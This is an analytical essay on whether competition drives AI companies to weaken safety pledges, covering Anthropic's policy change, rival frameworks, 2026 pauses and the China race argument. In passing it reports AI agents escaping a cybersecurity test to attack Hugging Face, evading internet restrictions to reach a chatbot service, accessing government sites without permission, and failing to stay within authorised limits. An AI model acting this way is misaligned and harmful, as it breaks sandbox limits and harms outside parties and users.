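| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
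| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall safeguards, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments resemble results from the formal models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger, and the first row is a promise to use a lead that way. The second row describes how a company would behave in an assurance game.

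However, neither row covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. If Anthropic built a highly capable model in January and expected a less careful company to have one in April, neither commitment would clearly require Anthropic to wait.

This gap has mattered more since November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for a highly capable model. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based that judgement on its rate of progress and the models it expects to build, but concluded in the documentation for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold. The first row could therefore apply as soon as such a model is imminent, provided Anthropic has a clear lead. Clear evidence of a lead would be hard to find with rivals as close as they were that autumn.

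Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same reason for the change as the policy does. He told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

A company's stated reason may not be its only one, and citing competition is more flattering than admitting inability. In the same version, Anthropic wrote that it couldn't yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It also dropped fixed lists of safeguards for future models as too rigid. A company without rivals might also have abandoned a pledge it didn't know how to keep. Earlier versions had loosened the rules without citing competition. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic extended the interval between full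 evaluations from three months to six, saying that frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests (Anthropic, 2026).

The original pledge may also have been weaker than it sounded. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, a member of Anthropic who takes significant responsibility for the change says the policy always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The writer accepts that Anthropic had let people believe it was committing to pause even if others didn't. In the comments, readers disagreed about whether an earlier essay on such commitments had meant a unilateral pause. One argued that the essay promised delay if needed, which would have been an odd way to express "unless others are not delaying".

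If the escape clause was always there, competition changed the policy's wording more than the company's plans. But the clause would then be evidence that Anthropic expected from the beginning that competition would limit its restraint.

The policy is also a prediction about future behaviour. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which one company pauses while less careful ones continue, had "not yet arisen". The change shows that competition affected what the company was willing to promise, but not that it had released a dangerous model because of a rival.

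Anthropic has since softened the change a little. In April it clarified that it could still pause when the policy did not require it. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it went further and said it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in situations the appendix does not cover. That leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement, where competitive pressure would have the most influence.

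### The same retreat elsewhere

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made parts of their frameworks depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

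Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. In it, the company wrote that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

OpenAI's provision lets it relax its rules when another company does. If every company may do this, a small relaxation by one careless competitor can lower everyone's standards at least a little, as in the laboratory game. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

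The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index suggests that the retreat from safety pledges is widespread. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

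Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on public documents. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Only five companies completed the institute's survey. Of the other four, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several reviewers, including Stuart Russell, share its concerns, which is a reason to treat the grades cautiously. The finding about pledges is less affected, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

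Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their models for others to adapt, since their customers can add the safety controls they need. It also said that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is a risk. Mistral was responding to the index's grades and did not address pause commitments. Anthropic's reply on pausing is effectively the collective action argument in its own policy, and OpenAI's is the conditions attached to its provision.

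Four companies moved in the same direction, which suggests a common cause, but that cause need not be competition. Their models were all approaching the thresholds they had set, so their promises were about to become expensive to keep. A monopolist in that position would also be tempted to revise its promise. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a competitor's safeguards improve. A company that weakened its promise because of competition should then be willing to strengthen it, while one that weakened it only to save money should not.

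### Releases under pressure

Google's response to ChatGPT is the best-known example of a company changing its plans because of a rival. Google had similar technology in 2022 but had mostly kept it from the public, partly because chatbots make false and offensive statements. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper reported that Google planned to introduce more than 20 new products, speed up its review process and reassess how much risk it would accept.

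Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bard made a factual error about a telescope in its first advertisement, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value. In April, Bloomberg reported that employees had warned before the launch that Bard was not ready. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority and presented Bard as an early experiment.

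The sequence is hard to explain without ChatGPT, but ChatGPT both threatened Google's search business and showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot despite its mistakes. A company with no rivals could have discovered that demand through its own trial and relaxed its standards too. The faster review process is better evidence of competitive pressure, because strong demand is a reason to release a product but not, by itself, a reason to review it more quickly.

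In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week so that the company could launch on schedule in May. The launch came the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess its newest models, down from months. One tester said that GPT-4, released in 2023, had been available to test for six months. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI attributed the shorter period to greater efficiency, including automated tests, and said it was confident in its methods.

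Both accounts could be partly true. Automation makes many tests faster, and an update to a familiar model needs less checking than a new model. But automation does not explain why a company would set a launch date before the tests are finished. Unhappy testers may also be more likely to talk to journalists, so news reports can show that rushed launches happen but not how common they are.

### Models that companies held back

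Competition does not always decide what companies do. In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the full version to produce misleading text. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI had little to lose commercially by withholding the full GPT-2 model, since it was not a product and few companies were working on anything similar. Even so, two graduate students published their own copy in August, three months before OpenAI released the original. This is a small-scale example of the futility argument, that holding a model back achieves less once others can reproduce it.

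Anthropic made a similar decision in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available AI had narrowed. Anthropic became less cautious about releasing Claude once a rival's product had removed its reason for holding back.

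In October 2026, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for abandoning its pause commitment and spending heavily on computing power. He also cited a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied with examples of the company's restraint, including delaying Claude Mythos, filtering biology requests aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost the company a lot, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

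All three models were ahead of what the public could use when their developers held them back. That fits the view that a lead allows a company to be careful, but a simpler explanation is that only a leader has much reason to hold a model back, because a model no better than its rivals adds little danger. The examples also don't show how long the companies would have waited without competition, and they may have held the models back partly for the publicity.

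### What data would isolate competition?

For every release, researchers would want to know when the model was finished, how long the company and outside testers spent checking it, and how close the best rival was. They could then see whether the same company tests for less time when a rival is close. Comparing releases from the same company would remove the effect of cultural differences between companies, such as Anthropic's greater interest in safety.

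Researchers comparing how long companies test their models would have to account for how much each model differs from the previous one and how much of the testing is automated. If automation explains the shorter tests, testing time should fall steadily regardless of how close rivals are. If competition explains them, testing time should fall when a rival catches up and rise again when the rival falls behind.

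If testing times typically vary by about ten days and a close rival shortens them by a week, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 16 × (10/7)² releases in each group by a standard rule of thumb, or about 33 with a close rival and 33 without. At the 2026 rate of 44 models by mid-November, a year and a half of releases would be enough if they divided evenly between the two groups.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei as saying that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so nearly all recent releases have had a close rival. Comparing releases with and without close rivals would therefore probably reveal little. Researchers could instead look for surprises that change the competition for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a rival's launch slipping because a chip supplier delivered late. If a company that learns of the delay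 then spends longer testing its own model, the change in competition is the likely reason.

Companies hold most of the evidence on whether competition changes what they do, and they publish little of it. They announce when they release a model but rarely say when they finished training it, so outsiders cannot calculate how long testing took. Auditors or evaluators working inside the companies could record the dates without revealing anything about how a model works.

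## What do the company slowdowns of 2026 show?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they slowed down in the second half of 2026 while their rivals kept going. This should not happen if competition leaves companies no choice but to race. How much it counts against the racing explanation depends on what each company lost by slowing down, what prompted it to do so, and whether it could make up the lost time.

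### From a letter to a pause

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The letter asked the US government to help develop the tools that would make a later slowdown possible. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the companies gave up nothing by endorsing it.

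OpenAI was the first company to stop something. In July, its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents.

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a narrower pause, in which the company stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

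By early September OpenAI was asking for help to slow down (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Altman told staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company that can't serve all its customers gives up less by postponing a training run, because it can use the freed chips to earn money.

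### Amodei's September plan

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. It proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that industry and democratic governments jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman promised to match it and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

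The only step both companies were willing to take alone was also the only one of the three that doesn't slow anything by itself. It could still matter, because evaluators can check whether a company keeps a later promise to slow down. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz judges that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

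OpenAI paused again in late September, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno reported in *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* that an agent in a training task had found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images. It also reported that agents had accessed government websites without permission.

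On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, and by the next day OpenAI had put eight variants of the GPT-6.2 models on an online marketplace, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If the new model replaced the shelved one, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned.

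### A proposed limit that everyone could measure

In October, Altman described to his staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get all the frontier developers to agree on one.

Developers can agree on a limit only if they can measure it the same way. Pachocki (2026) proposed a measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage not seen in training and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the correct token, and log-perplexity is the average loss over the text. A model that always narrowed the next token to ten equally likely options would have a perplexity of 10.

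GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, or 2.1 tokens. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

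OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example is a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal does not specify what the milestone would be, how developers would measure it or who would verify it.

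Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of ability because it captures only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that by this measure GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training, so a limit based on perplexity alone would not have stopped it. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its own private code.

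The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer agreeing to the proposal in the post or in early coverage. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, then supported it and published a score of 0.819 for his company's base model, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). The score was close to the one for the base model of OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. Supporting a common limit is easier for a company in that position than for OpenAI, because the limit would stop the leaders first and give the company time to catch up.

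### The announcements of 30 November

Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", and announced three measures.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he also said that no safety or security incident led to the decision, which Anthropic made "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

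Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), it introduced an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, but safety research is exempt.

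The company also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and compliance, and planned to move more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale capability research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that this research would recover part of the lost time.

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which developers could loosen as they grew more confident in their safeguards. They also wanted developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each new level of capability. They argued that common standards were necessary so that careful companies would not lose out to others, but they proposed no way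 to enforce the limits.

Altman and Brockman pointed to their own September pause, which they said had come "at a real competitive cost". Webtekno noted that it was unclear whether the pause was still in effect.

### What each step cost

| Step | Followed an incident? | Depended on rivals? | Could the company recover the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Yes | No | Mostly, since it lasted about two weeks |
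| OpenAI pauses work on its best models, September | Yes | No | Unclear, because its length is unknown |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No, but the model failed internal tests | No | Mostly, with GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI publishes its perplexity scores | No | No | No, because rivals keep the information |
| OpenAI proposes common limits | No | Yes | It has given up nothing yet |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | No, by its own account | No | Partly, through smaller-scale research |
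| Anthropic pauses general releases | None reported | No | Partly, if it keeps selling to vetted customers |
| Anthropic waits 14 days | None reported | No | It loses little |

A company has reasons to pause after such an incident even if it has no rivals and cares only about its own interests, because agents that attack other companies expose their developer to lawsuits and investigations. OpenAI's two pauses are therefore weak evidence that it would give up its position for the sake of safety.

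Anthropic's pretraining delay is harder to reconcile with racing. The company delayed even though its safety framework did not clearly require it to when less careful competitors were close behind. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would have used up half of it.

Six weeks is short, though, given Anthropic's pace. METR estimates that the company's benchmark scores were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. If progress stopped completely for six weeks of a year, the company would still advance about 1.7 times (1.9 × 46/52) as fast over that year as it used to. To return to its old pace, it would have to stop for about 25 weeks. The real loss is probably smaller than six weeks of progress because other research continues, although a late base model could delay the models that Anthropic builds on it.

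The 14-day wait slows a company even less, because its researchers can use the previous model in the meantime and lose only the speedup from the new one. If a new model made research 10% faster, a 14-day wait would set the company back 1.4 days of progress. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would set it back six to nine days.

The effect on revenue also comes late. Anthropic earns most of its money from models less than six months old, and Fable 5.2 will not reach that age until May 2027. Delaying a pretraining run from November to January does not reduce sales this winter. The pause on general releases could reduce them, but Anthropic announced it three weeks after its newest model went on sale.

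### Can anyone check the delay?

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter post by a software developer sceptical of AI companies' warnings, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough and which research counts as safety research during the 14-day wait.

The same writer noticed that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay. Its prospectus, filed on 26 October, told investors that the company had recently postponed pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". He takes this as a sign that Anthropic presented the delay first to investors as a risk and then to everyone else as an example of leadership. The prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real, because Anthropic is legally liable for its contents, and he accepts that something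 was postponed.

He adds that Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos for about four months, from February to June, which was longer than the six-week delay and drew much less publicity.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November to close at $106.45, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an AP story published by ABC News. The rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy shares. Careful investors would also have known about a delay since October. We can conclude at most that the announcement did not cause a fall large enough to outweigh the buying.

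### Did rivals slow down too?

OpenAI had already paused for its own reasons, and its statement of 30 November did not announce a new delay. The company's pretraining scores improved unusually fast in 2026, which it attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased model. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI trends, suspects that the graph's shape is partly a measurement artefact. If the graph is right, OpenAI paused twice in 2026 and still made its fastest progress in years in pretraining, the stage of training that Pachocki considers the best guide to how AI is advancing.

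Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call in September, but Google's releases since then show no sign of a slowdown. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That source is a repost, so it is weak evidence for the exact number.

Google's releases are an imperfect guide to whether it has slowed down, because it would have started training those models months earlier. A decision in September to slow down might not affect its launches until 2027. But Google has less excuse than OpenAI for keeping such a decision quiet, since publicizing it would make its rivals more likely to show restraint.

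### Weak race, small delays or greater danger

One interpretation is that the race is weaker than the companies claim. If Anthropic can postpone its next model without losing customers or staff, it could probably have been more careful all along, and competition was partly an excuse. OpenAI shelved a flagship model and remained one of the leaders. But this interpretation doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, then delayed a model in the autumn. It would gain support if a company paused for six months or more while a rival took the lead, and the paused company lost little revenue.

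Another interpretation is that the delays are too small to be evidence against a fierce race. Companies may be choosing pauses that do little harm to their competitive position, while most products arrive on schedule and capability research continues. If so, we would expect Anthropic to begin pretraining in January whatever the state of its safety work, use extra computing power to make up the time, and release its next major model about when customers would have expected it anyway. This interpretation would be hard to defend if Anthropic instead extended the delay into the spring after Google or OpenAI released something better.

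Or perhaps executives now think the danger is greater, and this has changed what they stand to gain from racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that race when the danger is low will slow down on their own once it is high enough. The order of events fits this explanation. OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked other organisations. Anthropic's slowdown pledge in June applied only if every rival joined, according to Tech Trenches, but the November delay had no such condition. By then Anthropic had also told investors that it had reached its own threshold for AI that greatly speeds up research.

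If perceived danger is causing the delays, they should lengthen when test results are worrying and shorten when safeguards improve, regardless of what rivals release. Companies that see the same evidence should also respond similarly, so Google's releases fit this interpretation poorly. Google may judge the danger differently, or it may have been slower to react because its own agents had caused no comparable public incident.

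In January Amodei said he would prefer a full pause if every competitor joined, but in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still object if the pause included everyone. If he would, a rival's promise to stop would not persuade Anthropic to stop, and Anthropic could at most agree to slow down.

I think the evidence at the start of December best fits companies that had become more worried but were still unwilling to lose their place, though new facts would quickly change my reading. Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps that companies concerned only with racing would not have taken, but they kept nearly all of them short enough to recover from. The next useful evidence will be when Anthropic starts pretraining, what safety work it has finished by then, and whether its embedded evaluators can confirm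 both.

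## Does rivalry with China make slowing down pointless?

Another version of the futility argument is that Chinese companies would carry on even if American companies all agreed to slow down or a law forced them to. It has three premises: China is close behind the United States, it would not slow down if the Americans did, and whoever builds the most powerful AI first will gain a lasting advantage. If all three are true, American restraint would only change which country gains that advantage.

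*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names several people who argue along these lines. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that it was important to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

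### How far behind is China?

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It starts from an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's author therefore thinks the true American lead is about two months longer.

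The more important estimate is how far behind China would be if it could not follow American work closely. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. One form is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese companies can also read about new techniques, steal secrets, or buy training data and practice environments for a fraction of what American companies paid a few months earlier.

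ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates that distillation reduces the lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap Epoch measured, which gives the estimate modest support. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation.

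The 6.5-month figure is the least certain, because it depends on a few experiments, such as those the Chinese company DeepSeek ran with its R1 model, and other estimates vary a lot. ChinaTalk's author suspects that the total effect of drafting is larger, because distillation is only one part of it. The author doubts that cleverer use of chips explains why Chinese companies are close behind, since companies with more chips can run more experiments, and Chinese efficiency gains spread to American companies too.

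Drafting may also be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. But resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a model's actions remain visible when it writes and tests code, even if its developer hides its reasoning. In February, Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with its models to Chinese companies, including roughly 13 million to MiniMax, which focused on coding agents. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved, and Anthropic, the source of these figures, supports tighter controls on China.

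### What would a slowdown cost?

If ChinaTalk is right about drafting, the first two premises conflict. China is close behind partly because American companies keep showing it what works, so its progress would probably slow somewhat if theirs did, whatever its government wanted.

In one of the two ways of slowing AI that ChinaTalk considers, the government limits research inputs, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. Giving up a large share of the chips would therefore reduce the lead less than it seems.

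IFP's numbers allow a rough check. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it accounts for 13 months of lead, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The table shows the eventual lead if American companies cut the computing power they use for research and Chinese companies did not. Nobody knows whether drafting recovers a fixed share of the lead or a fixed number of months, so the table shows both cases.

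| American advantage in computing power | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |
| 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | None |

Halving research would leave the United States ahead in every case. The tenfold cut in the last row would use up nearly the whole lead. The AI Futures Project's proposal would mean a similar cut for the companies in Gan's model, from 50% to 5% of computing power. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore looks sound for a moderate limit but doubtful for the strict limits that reduce the risk most, unless China also accepts a limit or loses access to chips.

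China may lose some access to computing power. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* explains that in November the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. If that halved China's computing power, by the same arithmetic it would add about three months to the American lead, enough to offset a halving of American research.

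Limiting automated research is riskier for the leader than the table suggests. Suppose automation doubles the speed of progress, and Chinese companies learn to automate research while American companies are not allowed to. An American lead worth nine months of ordinary progress would then disappear in nine months.

In the other scenario, companies keep building at full speed but hold each new model back longer for safety tests. This isn't pacing, but ChinaTalk thinks American regulation is heading this way. The delay also leaves Chinese companies with older models to learn from.

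Suppose American companies already hold their best models for two months before release, China is seven months behind the released models, and a law adds six months to the wait. If Chinese progress depended entirely on released models, China would go from nine months behind the best unreleased models to 15. If it did not depend on them at all, China would stay nine months behind the best unreleased models but be only one month behind the released ones. ChinaTalk expects the gap with unreleased models to hold steady or perhaps widen.

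The delay would reduce the companies' sales. ChinaTalk argues that the lost revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese competitors, but waiting an extra six months would be very expensive for a company like Anthropic, which relies on sales of its newest models. The delay also does nothing about models that are dangerous inside the company, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China, but acknowledges that nobody knows exactly what a slowdown would look like. The estimates also describe only one point in time, and China will depend less on following American companies if it builds good chips of its own. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, though he also has a policy to defend.

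### Is China trying to win?

The second premise is partly about China's intentions. The Chinese government has wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, when it published a plan to become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But leading in AI doesn't have to mean racing to superintelligence. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through industry and public services, and its headline target is more than 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027.

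China also regulated chatbots before the United States did. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI that could sway opinion have had to assess its security and register their algorithms with the authorities. These rules mostly aim to control speech, and they exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. They show that Beijing is willing to delay its companies' products, but they give little evidence about whether it would limit their research.

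Chinese companies sound more ambitious than their government does in its plans. The founder of DeepSeek has said his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke in 2025 of going beyond AGI to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race. In their view, the American government has not raced consistently either, since it let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China.

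The qualification "at least in public" matters because a government that was racing would have reasons to hide it, and a country that is behind can benefit from following without announcing a race. The evidence is enough to reject confident claims that China will never slow down, but not to show that it would.

### Talking a race into existence

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race is dangerous in itself, apart from the dangers of an actual race. Officials who believe they are racing see safety rules as a handicap and cooperation as naive, even if the other country has no plans to race.

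The assurance game shows how this could work. With the invented payoffs used earlier, restraint is China's better choice only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the United States will also hold back. A speech that lowered this confidence from 70% to 60% would make racing the better choice, and China's preparations would then seem to prove the speech right.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a later paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

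A company that profits from the China argument could still be right about China, but its lobbying is a reason to check the premises. Epoch's estimate of a seven-month gap holds up, since Epoch has no obvious stake in it. The claim that China is racing to superintelligence has much weaker support.

### What would the lead be worth?

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments for staying ahead. He thought the United States should compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would let it "cash in" some of that lead to make superintelligence safe. A leader has the same advantage in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But this is an argument for slowing down at some point, because the United States can use its lead for safety work only if it is willing to shorten that lead.

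Rendall and colleagues doubt other parts of his plan. It requires China not to attack before the United States finishes. China must then either accept an American safety regime or lose its government without unacceptable harm. The plan also requires Washington to care about safety once it has won.

Nobody knows whether building superintelligence first would give a country a decisive advantage. Some writers think superintelligence could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly.

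Even if the first country wins everything, the United States shouldn't necessarily race. Let a future in which the United States wins and keeps control of its AI be worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a Chinese win without catastrophe *v*. Suppose racing gives the United States a 90% chance of being first and the world a 25% chance of catastrophe, while slowing down reduces these to 70% and 15%. The expected value of racing is 0.75(0.9 + 0.1*v*) and that of slowing down is 0.85(0.7 + 0.3*v*), so slowing down is better if *v* is above about 0.44.

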